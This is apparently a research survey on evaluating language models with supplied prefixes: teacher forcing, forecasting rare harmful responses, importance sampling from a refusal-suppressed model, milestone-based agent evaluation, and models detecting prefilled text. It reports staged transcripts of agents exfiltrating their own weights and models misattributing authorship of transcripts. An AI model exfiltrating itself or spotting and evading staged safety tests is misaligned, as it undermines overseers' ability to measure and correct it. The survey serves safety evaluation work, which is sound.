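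On multiple-choice tests, the log-probability of the correct answer can follow training compute much more closely than accuracy does. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) measured how closely the score on each question followed compute, using five model families and 12 benchmarks. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the log-probability of the correct answer had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. Dividing the probability of the correct answer by the total for all the listed options reduced that share to 40%, and scoring each answer as right or wrong reduced it further. Using the Brier score instead hardly helped.

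This happens because the wrong options' probabilities change with scale too. Suppose a larger model raises the probability of the correct option from 0.01 to 0.04 and that of a wrong option from 0.005 to 0.06. The correct option has become four times as likely, but the model now gets the question wrong.

For answers the model writes itself, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, used the probability of complete reference solutions. They tested the Pythia models, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters and at several points in training, on 128 school mathematics problems and 128 competition problems. The score to forecast was pass-at-*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* sampled attempts is right. They fitted the curve

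$$-\log(\text{pass-at-}k) = \xi_0 + K_0\,[-\log G]^{\kappa},$$

where *G* is the average probability of the reference solutions and the other three values, which depend on *k*, come from the data. On the school problems, estimates of these three values were stable even when the data included only models that took about 100,000 times less compute to train than the largest. Curves based on compute needed models within a factor of about 30 to 300 of the largest.

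The more stable forecasts predicted the largest model's pass rate about as accurately as the curves based on compute, with slightly lower error for few attempts and slightly higher error for many. The 2025 study of downstream metrics skips the likelihood stage and reports that a simple power law links accuracy directly to compute if the ratio of training tokens to parameters stays the same.

In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) used more of the information in each teacher-forced pass. They gave models solutions written by stronger models and computed 80 statistics from the last 1,000 tokens of each solution. These included the rank of the reference token, whether it was among the model's top few choices, and the uncertainty of the model's prediction. Some of the statistics were averages that gave more weight to rare tokens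 or uncertain positions. Such averages are less affected by a problem common in tests of edited models, where a correct prefix makes many tokens easy to predict.

The researchers compared 18 reasoning models on six difficult benchmarks. A ranking built from all 80 statistics had an average rank correlation of 0.81 with the models' accuracy, against 0.54 for the best single statistic and 0.36 for loss on general web text. They used the models' known results on four benchmarks to learn how to combine the statistics, then tested the combination on the other two. The method therefore still requires some graded generation, though not on the task of interest.

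Teacher-forced scoring can rate even a model that solves none of the problems, which makes it useful for small models. Across 25 collections of training text, a single statistic from tiny models correctly predicted more than 85% of the time which of two collections would produce the better one-billion-parameter model. Testing small models directly on the benchmarks took roughly 10,000 times as much compute to reach similar accuracy.

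Patel and colleagues also forecast a 7-billion-parameter model's final accuracy on ten multiple-choice benchmarks from checkpoints about an eighteenth of the way through training. Their average error was 0.024, compared with 0.059 when forecasting from loss and 0.055 from compute. But their method gave the best forecast on only five of the ten benchmarks, and on OpenBookQA its error was 0.069 while the compute forecast was almost exact. They have not tested it on open-ended writing, translation or agentic tasks. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) reports that long-range forecasts of benchmark results in general remain noisier and less reliable than forecasts of loss.

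### Forecasting harm from queries that seem safe

A developer may test a model on a few thousand queries before releasing it to people who send billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), mostly at Anthropic, try to predict failures that appear only at the larger scale. They start from a query's elicitation probability, the chance that a sampled response to it shows the behaviour in question. Two queries that are refused every time in a small test may have very different elicitation probabilities, such as one in a thousand and one in a billion.

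Most of the danger comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, so the method extrapolates from the top of the distribution. It converts each elicitation probability *p* into a score,

$$\psi = -\log(-\log p),$$

which rises with *p*. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, says that for many distributions the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score is nearly a straight line when the score is high. The researchers fit the line to the ten highest scores in the evaluation set. If *Q*(*n*) is the score that one query in *n* exceeds, then

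$$\log\frac{1}{n} = a\,Q(n) + b,$$

and they solve for *Q*(*n*) at the size of the planned deployment.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one query in 90 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶ and one in 900 has at least 10⁻⁴. Testing ten times as many queries then cuts the magnitude of the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. In a straight-line extrapolation, each further factor of ten cuts it by another third, to 2.67 and then 1.78. The forecast for the worst of 90,000 queries is therefore about 10⁻¹·⁷⁸, or one response in 60, although the worst query in the test would succeed only once in 10,000 attempts.

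For each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances, the researchers' main experiments used 100,000 model-generated queries meant to elicit instructions for making it. They tested two Claude models and their base models. They used 900 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, and 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

Across all the evaluation and deployment sizes, 72% of these worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Fitting a bell curve to all the scores instead gave an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for extrapolating from the top ten scores.

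Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one bad response when each of *n* queries gets a single answer,

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i).$$

If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%, so a deployment can be risky even if no single query is. In one study, forecasts of this risk from 1,000 test queries were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

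The extrapolation assumes that later queries resemble the test queries, but attackers adapt. It also depends on ten queries, so a different test set can give quite a different line. The researchers checked extrapolations only up to a factor of about 1,000, because generating enough queries to check a forecast for billions would cost too much.

### Three ways to measure one query

Calculating an elicitation probability exactly would require adding up the probabilities of every harmful response, so Jones and colleagues used three substitutes.

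| Measure | Work per query | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of one fixed harmful output | One forward pass | Every other wording |
| Probability of a key word, given the words before it in that output | One forward pass | The chance that the model writes those words first |
| Share of sampled outputs that contain the key word | 100 to 500 generated outputs | Behaviour too rare to appear in the samples |

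The three numbers can be very different for the same query. Suppose the words before the key word have a joint probability of 10⁻⁶, the key word has a probability of 0.3 after them, and the rest of the output has a probability of 0.5 after that. The fixed output has a probability of 1.5 × 10⁻⁷, while the key-word measure gives 0.3. If the model also gives the information in many other wordings, the true rate might be 0.002. An evaluator who drew 100 samples would then have an 82% chance of never seeing the information.

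The key-word measure is realistic only if an attacker can write the start of the model's response, as some interfaces allow. Otherwise, it describes what the model would do after a prefix that it would almost never produce. The sampled measure comes closest to what Jones and colleagues want to know, but it checks only for the key word, so it would count a refusal or instructions that don't work as a success if they contained that word.

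They relied mostly on the two measures that need little compute and used sampling as a check. They tested the newer Claude 3.5 Haiku on 10,000 queries, with 100 outputs each, or 500 where successes were very rare. That requires at least a million generated outputs per substance, compared with 10,000 forward passes. The highest elicitation probabilities again often followed the expected line, and the average error for the worst query was 0.17 orders of magnitude. This supports the extrapolation, but only for substances where sampling produced some successes. It doesn't show that the probability of a fixed output is close to the rate of harmful answers for a given query.

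One test of misaligned behaviour used two-option questions about actions such as seeking power, with 100,000 different system prompts (the instructions that set up a model for a particular job). One forward pass gives the probability of both options, so no harmful wording is missed. But the researchers note that a model's choice on such a question may not match its behaviour in an open-ended task.

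### Counting every harmful answer

Teacher-forced scoring takes less compute than sampling but covers only one text at a time. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) have since eased this trade-off in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* by sampling from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and correcting the result with teacher-forced scores. They first measured how much ordinary tests miss, using 313 harmful requests with no attempt to trick the model. The table shows the share of requests that received at least one harmful response, according to an automated judge.

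| Model | One greedy response | 10,000 sampled responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The judge may have wrongly flagged some harmless responses in the last column. A judge that wrongly flagged one safe response in 10,000 would flag at least one safe response to 63% of the requests. The 17.9% for Olmo suggests that this judge errs less often than that, at least on Olmo's refusals.

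To create the unsafe version, they add a fixed vector to the model's internal activations, which makes it refuse less often. They then mix its predictions with those of the original model, or switch back to the original after the first few tokens, so that the responses remain ones the original could plausibly write. The estimate of the original model's rate of harm is

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{P(x_i \mid q)}{U(x_i \mid q)}\,h(x_i),$$

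where $x_1$ to $x_k$ are responses sampled from the unsafe version, *P* and *U* are their sequence probabilities under the original and the unsafe version, and *h* is 1 if the judge calls a response harmful and 0 otherwise. This is importance sampling. Each sampled response serves as the reference answer for a teacher-forced pass through the original model.

Suppose 250 of 500 responses are harmful, and the original model is on average 0.0002 times as likely to write them as the model that generated them. The original model's estimated rate of harmful responses is then 0.5 × 0.0002, or one in 10,000. At that rate, 500 samples from the original model would have a 95% chance of including no harmful responses. In tests, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples to match estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples.

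Teacher-forced scoring can still miss harmful responses that the original model would write but the unsafe version hardly ever would. The estimate is right on average over many runs, but a single run that doesn't include such responses gives too low a figure without any warning. Ten thousand ordinary samples are too few to check very small estimates, such as the 5 × 10⁻¹² that Angell and colleagues report for one request to Phi-4. The method also needs access to the model's weights, and they tested it only on single requests to models that don't reason before answering.

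The estimates vary greatly with wording. For one request to Phi-4, the probability of harm was about one in a million, but 19% for the worst of 25 ordinary paraphrases. Scoring only one phrasing, however precisely, therefore leaves most of the risk unmeasured.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs no unsafe version of the model. The program generates many responses in parallel and pauses at intervals to sort the partial texts into groups by how likely they seem to end in the rare event, based on the model's internal activations. It then copies the likelier ones, drops some of the others, and adjusts their weights so that each group keeps the same total weight.

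For example, a run of 100 partial texts starts with a weight of 0.01 for each. If two look promising, the program can replace them with 50 copies in total, each with a weight of 0.0004, and continue each copy separately. If one copy ends in the event, the estimate is 0.0004, whereas one success in 100 ordinary samples would give 0.01. The estimate is right on average however the program sorts the texts, but poor sorting makes it vary widely from run to run. Liu and colleagues note that an event with a probability of 10⁻⁵ may need about a million ordinary samples. Their method reduces that number without calculating the probability of any particular text.

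Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, use a technique from statistical physics. They repeatedly cut a response at some point, let the model write a new ending, and accept or reject the result by a rule that favours the rare property. They then reweight the responses to correct for that preference. They used this method to estimate how often a small model trained on children's stories writes text that is hard to read. They suggest using such estimates for individual prompts in the extrapolation of Jones and colleagues, so that it would no longer rely on a fixed harmful output.

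### When the rare thing is the input

Under greedy decoding, the only uncertainty is which query the model receives. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, estimate the chance that a random input makes a particular token the model's top choice. A forward pass shows whether this happens for one input, but not how likely it is across all the inputs someone might send.

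The experiments used transformers with one, two and four layers and eight kinds of random input, such as strings of Python code. Each setting had 256 target tokens with true probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, measured by running the model on about 4.3 billion random inputs. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times, so ordinary sampling would nearly always return an estimate of zero.

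Their best methods were forms of importance sampling that search for inputs likely to produce the target token, then correct the estimate for the bias this introduces. This fails if the search finds no such input. They give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. Finding an input with a given hash is practically impossible, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating hashes as random.

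The researchers therefore also tried to estimate the probability without finding an input that produces the target token. One method records the model's internal activations on 65,536 inputs and splits each into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines every first part with every second part to make about 4.3 billion artificial activations, and estimates the probability as the share that would produce the target token. This was less accurate than searching for such inputs, but more accurate than ordinary sampling. The researchers still consider the approach promising because developers could train a model to lower the estimate even when they can't find a bad input to train on.

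Wu and Hilton acknowledge that single tokens are unrealistic targets, since a developer could filter them out. The harmful behaviours people worry about involve long responses or actions in the outside world. Their random inputs consist of independently chosen tokens, unlike the text a user would write.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) continues this work on models of the same sizes. It reports that input searches often return zero for the rarest tokens, while the method that recombines activations tends to overestimate their probability because the two parts aren't independent. The paper's alternative reaches the rare event in steps. A probability of 10⁻⁹, for example, is the product of nine steps that each have a one-in-ten chance. At each step, the program keeps the activations that pass and makes varied copies of them for the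 next step. It draws the activations from a fitted distribution, so any mismatch between that distribution and the model's real activations affects its estimates.

The best estimator depended on how the researchers weighted overestimates and underestimates. When the two counted about equally, the stepwise method was better for the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied for the two-layer one. When underestimates counted much more, recombining activations could be better, because its errors were usually overestimates. Parulekar and Liu suggest that an estimator that errs high may be better for auditing catastrophic failures, while the less biased one suits uses where false alarms are a serious problem.

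## What changes when the supplied prefix is a conversation turn or a task step?

An evaluator can also supply whole turns of a conversation or whole steps of a task. The model then writes the next turn or step, so the score comes from generated text, not token probabilities. The evaluator still has to choose between a correct history from a reference and the history the model would have produced. With tokens, it is easy to relate scores from the two histories, because the teacher-forced probabilities multiply to the probability that the model writes the whole reference answer. This is harder with turns and steps, because a conversation or task can go well in many ways and a reference records only one.

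### A history of somebody else's answers

QuAC is a dataset of conversations about short passages of text, in which one person asked questions without seeing the passage and another answered them from it. In the usual test, the model answers each question given the passage, the earlier questions and the human answers to them, even if its own answers were different. Its answers are scored by F1, which measures word overlap with the human answers on a scale from 0 to 100.

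*Ditch the Gold Standard* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2021) compared this test with two others. One keeps the recorded questions but puts the model's own answers into the history. In the other, people talked to four models about 100 of the passages, producing 1,446 conversations with 15,059 question-answer pairs. The questioners marked the answers after reading the passage, two more people checked them, and the majority vote set the final mark.

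| Model | Reference history (F1) | Own history, recorded questions (F1) | Live conversations (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 63.2 | 54.6 | 82.6% |
| GraphFlow | 64.9 | 49.6 | 81.0% |
| HAM | 65.4 | 57.2 | 87.8% |
| ExCorD | 67.7 | 61.2 | 87.9% |

Every model did worse with its own answers in the history than with the reference answers, and GraphFlow lost 15.3 points. Accuracy in live conversations is higher than on recorded ones, partly because a recording contains one answer to each question while a person can accept any good one, so only the models' rankings can be compared. GraphFlow ranks above BERT with the reference history but below it in live conversations. ExCorD is clearly ahead of HAM with the reference history, but the two are level in live conversations. GraphFlow ranks last when the models use their own history, as it did when people judged the answers.

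The evidence for a changed ranking is limited. BERT leads GraphFlow by 1.6 points in live conversations, but with about 3,700 questions per model, the standard error of that difference is about 0.9 points, and more if the questions within a conversation aren't independent. GraphFlow's score fell by much more than 1.6 points when it was given its own history, partly because it recognized fewer unanswerable questions. All four models either copy words from the passage or declare the question unanswerable. GraphFlow identified 59% of the unanswerable questions with the reference history but only 33% with its own, while the other three models lost between two and seven points on the same measure. On answerable questions alone, people rated GraphFlow above BERT, at 83.2% against 75.9%.

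### Recorded questions stop making sense

Using the model's own answers breaks the test in another way, because the people who asked the recorded questions were reacting to the recorded answers. In one example, the first question is about the first song of the band Frenzal Rhomb. The recorded answer is "Punch in the Face", and the next question is "How did it fare?" If the model has instead called the first question unanswerable, "it" no longer refers to anything.

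Li and colleagues read 100 conversations with ExCorD, the best of the four models, and found that 23% of the questions became invalid once the history contained the model's own answers. In 44% of the invalid questions, a pronoun or phrase had lost its referent. Another 39% no longer fitted the conversation. For example, one was about a mumps diagnosis the model had never mentioned. In the remaining 17%, the correct answer had changed.

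Even a correct answer from the model can leave the next scripted question referring to something that was never mentioned. Of the questions that lost their referent, 37% followed an open question that the model had answered correctly but differently from the reference. The drop from the reference-history score to the own-history score therefore reflects both the model's mistakes and the test's use of scripted questions.

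Li and colleagues tried to repair the script automatically. A program identified what each pronoun referred to in the recorded history and in the model's history, and where the two differed, it replaced the pronoun with the name from the recorded history. It found invalid questions with a precision and a recall of 72%. The scores changed little (ExCorD rose from 61.2 to 61.9, and GraphFlow fell from 49.6 to 48.2). They also checked whether each automatic test favored the same model as the live conversations on each passage. For most pairs of models, the repaired test agreed with the live conversations most often, but always on fewer than 70% of passages.

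Even a perfect repair would leave the recorded questions in place, and people ask different questions when a model answers differently. About 20% of the questions in QuAC are unanswerable. In live conversations with BERT, HAM and ExCorD, the share was 33% to 35%, because a questioner who gets a refusal or a poor answer has little to follow up. With GraphFlow, which seldom refuses to answer, it was 21%. Because the four models were asked different questions, live accuracy isn't a clean comparison either. The models are also old and can only copy answers from a passage. Newer chat models write longer and more varied answers, so recorded questions probably stop fitting the conversation sooner.

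### Starting an agent halfway

An agent is a language model with software that lets it run commands, read the results and act again, so its early actions affect its later ones. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, using three models and two kinds of agent software. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and then followed different strategies. A score based on one run per problem varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run was used, and its standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature 0. Many claimed improvements are no larger than this variation.

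Supplying the early steps removes much of this variation and shows which later steps an agent can handle. The benchmark *SUPER* (2024) contains 45 tasks that involve setting up and running code from research papers, each with an expert's solution. It also contains 152 smaller problems, each made by cutting a piece out of an expert's solution. A program runs the remaining code, and the agent has to supply the missing piece. The best agent solved 46.1% of the smaller problems but only 16.3% of the whole tasks.

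The gap may also have causes other than compounding errors. The smaller problems come with a description of the remaining work, such as fixing an error so that training can finish. Agents were better at well-specified repairs than at exploring files to understand how the code fits together, and starting from the expert's code spares them much of that exploration. The benchmark also gives partial credit in free runs by searching the output for two to six "landmarks" per task, such as a message that training has completed. An agent can reach a landmark with the wrong settings, so partial credit can overstate progress too.

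### Multiplying the chances of each step

In safety testing, an agent may fail every run of the whole task, and evaluators then want to know how close it came. In 2024, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed several ways to estimate small chances of success. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) explains two of them and tests both against actual success rates.

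The milestone method divides a task into steps that the agent must complete in a fixed order. The evaluator starts the agent many times at the beginning of each step, as if it had already completed the earlier ones, and records how often it succeeds. If $M_i$ means that the agent has completed milestone *i* of *n*, the estimate for the whole task is

$$P(\text{task}) = P(M_1)\prod_{i=1}^{n-1} P(M_{i+1} \mid M_i).$$

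Multiplying the success rates of the steps has the form of the chain rule, but the chain rule gives an exact sequence probability only because the supplied tokens are the same tokens the model would have written in a successful run. An agent can complete a step in a tidy or a messy way, and the next step may be harder after a messy one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent completes the first step 10% of the time and then, from its own messy results, the second step 30% of the time. Its true chance of completing both is 3%. If the evaluator starts the second step from an expert's tidy solution and the agent succeeds 60% of the time, the estimate is 6%.

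The method's advantage is lower variance. If a task succeeds with probability *p*, the success rate over *N* whole runs has variance *p*(1 − *p*)/*N*. With *N* runs per milestone, the variance of the product is approximately

$$\frac{p^2}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\frac{1}{p_i}-1\right),$$

where $p_i$ is the chance of completing milestone *i*. Højmark and colleagues prove that this is never larger. Take two milestones with a 5% chance each, so that the whole task succeeds once in 400 attempts. A hundred whole runs have a 78% chance of producing no success at all, and most of them end at the first milestone and provide no information about the second. A hundred runs at each milestone take about as much compute and give an estimate with roughly a tenth of the variance.

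Højmark and colleagues tested the method on ten tasks with two to eight milestones, using GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo. They started each later step from one of the agent's own successful attempts at the previous step. They also ran each task 100 times from the beginning and graded these runs in two ways. For the strict grade, they required the right result at every milestone in the right order, and for the other they checked only the final answer. The table shows five of the tasks and includes the expert method, which the next part explains.

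| Task | Whole runs, strict grade | Milestone estimate | Whole runs, final answer only | Expert estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change a script twice | 1% | 0.1% | 3% | 0.8% |
| Follow puzzles through folders | 46% | 39.2% | 79% | 0.4% |
| Calculate volumes of freon | 58% | 55.6% | 91% | 0.2% |
| Calculate with a Fibonacci number | 27% | 24.8% | 29% | 1.7% |
| Keep doubling a number | 96% | 95.2% | 96% | 0.4% |

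The milestone estimates mostly agreed with the strict grade, with only one of the ten strict rates falling outside the estimate's 97.5% confidence interval. When runs were graded by the final answer alone, seven fell outside, and the method underestimated the agent. An agent that skips a milestone, completes two in the opposite order or finds another route can still reach the right answer, but the estimate leaves those runs out. A sequence probability similarly leaves out other wordings of the answer. Højmark and colleagues chose tasks that suited the method, so they expect a larger bias in open-ended work, such as debugging a large program whose faults can be fixed in any order.

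The script task was the only miss under the strict grade. Only seven of 100 attempts passed its first milestone, all seven did so with poor work, and every later run had to start from one of them. When the researchers started the second step from a human solution instead, the estimated success rate rose from 0.1% to 4.3%. They treat both estimates as wrong because the measured rate is 1%, but that rate comes from one success in 100 runs and is loosely compatible with either. The task does show that the choice of starting state can change an estimate by a factor of about 40.

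### Help from an expert

When an agent never gets past a milestone, even with the earlier ones supplied, Phuong and colleagues turn to an expert. At each step the program samples *N* possible actions and sorts them from the most to the least probable. The expert picks the first one that seems to make progress, and the agent continues from there. If the expert picks number *i* on the list, the method charges log₂(*i*(*i* + 1)) bits of help. Over *k* steps this converts to an estimated chance of success of

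$$\prod_{j=1}^{k}\frac{1}{i_j(i_j+1)}.$$

Picking the top action counts as one bit, which halves the estimate even if every action on the list would have worked. The doubling task has eight milestones, so eight top picks would give an estimate of 1/256, or 0.4%, for a task the agent completes 96% of the time. Højmark and colleagues describe the method as importance sampling with the wrong weights. The weight should cancel the advantage that the expert's choices give, but it depends only on the chosen action's position in the list.

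A different formula for the weights might reduce the error, but the researchers argue that no conversion from bits to success rates can be right for every task. An evaluator could add trivial steps to an easy task, such as printing a greeting, until it took as many bits as a hard one, but the two success rates would still be very different. The researchers also asked the expert how many of the sampled actions would make progress, and multiplied those shares. This gave an estimated success rate of 98.4% for the doubling task, but 23.9% for the freon task, where the true rate was 58% by the strict grade. This method assumes that an agent can't recover from the actions the expert rejects.

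As a last resort, Phuong and colleagues use teacher forcing to compute the probability of the sequence of actions in a human solution, with the computer's real outputs as context. This probability covers only one wording of one way to complete the task, so it can be many orders of magnitude below the agent's chance of success.

### When every run fails

An agent tested from prepared steps often succeeds at none of them. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) examine what such a result implies about an agent that can keep trying. Suppose all ten runs fail at each of four milestones. If every milestone had the same chance *p* of success, the probability of 40 failures in a row would be (1 − *p*)⁴⁰, which falls to 2.5% when *p* is 8.8%. So at 97.5% confidence, the chance of success could still be as high as 8.8% per milestone, or about one in 17,000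 for passing all four in a row.

The number of attempts that is safe to allow, counting each try at a milestone as one attempt, depends on whether the agent keeps its progress after a failure. If every failure sends it back to the beginning, its record of failures supports a claim that its chance of finishing is at most 1% for up to 169 attempts. If it keeps every milestone it has passed, the record supports that claim for only ten attempts. An agent that can save its work therefore needs far more testing, even when its record of failures is the same.

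These limits also assume that an agent never does better at a milestone in real use than from the prepared state. The test can't check this assumption, and it isn't enough for it to hold on average. Suppose an agent starts one run in ten with the right idea, which lets it complete both steps of a task, and fails both steps in every other run. Separate tests of the two steps from fresh starts each succeed 10% of the time. Multiplying these rates gives a 1% chance of completing the whole task, but the agent completes it 10% of the time. The calculation also assumes that the agent can't skip milestones or take another route, which seven of the ten tasks in the study by Højmark and colleagues appear to have allowed.

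### How a model can react to text it did not write

Evaluators often present a supplied prefix as the model's own earlier words in the transcript, which is called prefilling. A passage has the same effect whether the model sampled it or the evaluator pasted it in, which is why sequence probabilities are exact. But a pasted passage can be unlike anything the model would normally write, and the model may then behave differently than it does in situations it reaches on its own.

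Models trained as assistants predict the next token differently depending on whether they wrote the supplied text. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) measured the entropy of the next-token distribution, which is zero when one token has all the probability and rises as the probability spreads out. Five models answered the same 20 prompts, and each model then read all the answers as if it had written them. Every model's entropy was lowest on its own answers. Across model families, entropy was three to four times lower on a model's own text than on other text. The gap was close to zero in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest at about 70 billion. Llama-3.1-70B without the assistant training had no such gap.

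They also gave the assistant version of the model the same few words after two different requests. "Haggis is" is the natural start of a reply to a request to describe haggis. When asked to think of any food, the model has usually settled on one before it writes its first token, and that food may not be haggis. In all eight subjects they tried, entropy over roughly the next 300 tokens was higher when the supplied words followed the open request. The base model showed the opposite pattern, perhaps because it had not yet settled on an answer and the supplied words narrowed the options.

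This seems to happen partly because the network's activations encode how surprising each incoming token was. When G. and Lindsey pushed the activations towards the pattern for high surprise, entropy went up. They don't know how the surprise signal produces this effect, and some of the experiments used only one model, well behind the strongest available. A few unexpected words can therefore make the model less certain for a whole page, which lowers per-token averages and makes sampled continuations more varied. Something similar may have affected the distilled translation systems that looked faulty on human references.

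### Noticing the insertion and resisting it

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether models can tell that someone has altered their side of a conversation. They wrote 1,527 harmless either-or questions, such as whether the model prefers indie games or blockbusters, and kept those that a model answered the same way in all seven phrasings. Then they inserted text favouring the other option. Eight models had stable enough preferences and allowed prefilling. After each reply, they asked the model whether all the earlier text was its own (detection) and checked whether the reply had moved away from the inserted position (resistance).

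Claude Opus 4.5 never disowned text it had really written. The table shows how it responded to text arguing against its preference.

| Where the text went | Detected | Detected but followed | Resisted without detecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the model's reasoning | 34% | 11% | 25% |
| Start of its answer | 35% | 28% | 12% |
| A complete earlier turn | 9% | 4% | 28% |

Detection and resistance are only weakly related because they depend on different features of the inserted text. When another model had rewritten the text in its own style, the odds that Opus 4.5 detected it were 4.7 times higher, but resistance barely changed. Text that argued against the model's preference, compared with text that argued for it, raised the odds of resistance 32-fold but the odds of detection only 1.7-fold. A model that returns to its usual answer may therefore disagree with the inserted one without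 detecting that it was inserted.

Detection rates depend on how the researchers ask, and they normally required an immediate answer. With the most favourable question, Opus 4.5 detected 95% of the insertions into its reasoning. That condition is flawed, because Claude's interface does not accept inserted hidden reasoning and the researchers had to put a visible reasoning block into the reply. In 97% of the cases the model detected there, its answer cited the odd structure. Four of the eight models, including Gemma 3 and DeepSeek V3, detected almost nothing in the main tests. Gemma detected 96% of insertions rewritten in babyish internet slang, so its low score in the main tests seems to reflect a lack of obvious clues.

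On 331 questions about ethics and power-seeking, where evaluators are more likely to use prefills, Opus 4.5 resisted 87% of insertions into its reasoning, up from 49%. It detected the insertions at close to chance. It attributed its earlier answer to a leading question or called it "overthinking", and almost never mentioned that somebody else had written it. An evaluator who looks only for explicit suspicion would miss nearly all of the effect.

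### Transcripts of misbehaving agents

Some safety tests show a model a transcript in which an AI agent has begun to do something harmful, such as copying its own weights to another computer. The evaluator presents these steps as the model's own and records whether the model continues. Evaluators create these situations because they are rare in ordinary use. Like the key-word measure of harmful answers, the score is conditional on the supplied text, so it does not measure how often the model would begin such an action by itself.

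Wang and colleagues ran a test of this kind with 500 synthetic transcripts. GPT-5.2 avoided continuing the misbehaviour in about 94% of cases, and the much older Claude 3 Haiku in about 58%. Newer models may be better behaved, but they may also be better at spotting a staged transcript, in which case the test is weaker evidence of what they would do after misbehaving on their own. When asked who had written the earlier steps, Opus 4.5 correctly said that it had not for 88% of the transcripts.

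That figure has no control group, because real transcripts of a model's own serious misbehaviour are hard to obtain, so it can't separate recognition from a reluctance to admit bad conduct. For ordinary programming tasks, the researchers had both the model's own transcripts and others'. The later Claude Opus 4.6 answered "not me" almost regardless of who had written them, even for most of its own successful work. Gemini 2.5 Pro made the opposite error when shown a successful solution by Claude Sonnet 4.5, claiming to remember the whole thinking process.

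The testing software also added a tag to the agent's messages when it reloaded saved transcripts by GPT-5.2. The tag was invisible in the program people use to read the transcripts, but Opus 4.5 cited it as evidence that the text was not its own. Removing the tags changed its attribution rate by 24 percentage points on chat transcripts, by about nine points in the opposite direction on programming transcripts, and hardly at all on a third set. Because the tags made the supplied context differ from the one the original model had produced, even the exact argument for sequence probabilities would not have applied.

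In a third experiment, the researchers replaced one assistant turn in each of 198 conversations and tested 14 models. When asked how likely tampering was, Opus 4.6 rated replaced turns higher than original ones about 80% of the time, where chance is 50%. When only continuing the conversation, every model mentioned tampering in fewer than 1% of cases.

### Controls for inserted text

Wang and colleagues recommend that developers measure both detection and resistance before releasing a model, and report them separately. Their experiments suggest using two comparison groups: untouched transcripts, which show how often a model denies writing its own words, and transcripts with inserted text that supports the model's usual answer, which distinguish recognizing an insertion from disagreeing with it. Evaluators should also read the raw requests that reach the model, since the hidden tags appeared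 nowhere else.

An evaluator can make inserted text harder to detect by making it more like the model's own. When Opus 4.5 wrote the insertions itself, with five of its ordinary replies as examples, its detection rates fell from 34%, 35% and 9% to 6%, 0% and 0%. Resistance fell too, but by less, so text that a model no longer flags can still change what it does. Warning the model about tampering is not a substitute, because although it raised detection by 24 to 28 percentage points, it also made the model more likely to abandon a position nobody had tampered with, from 1% to 12% when the insertion was a complete earlier turn.

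If the model's probabilities are available, the evaluator can also use teacher forcing to score the inserted text and compare its perplexity with that of the model's own turns in similar conversations. Neither study ran this check. A much higher perplexity means that the test starts from a point the model would rarely reach. A similar perplexity doesn't prove that the text is typical, because a fluent passage can be probable word by word and still take a position that the model never takes.
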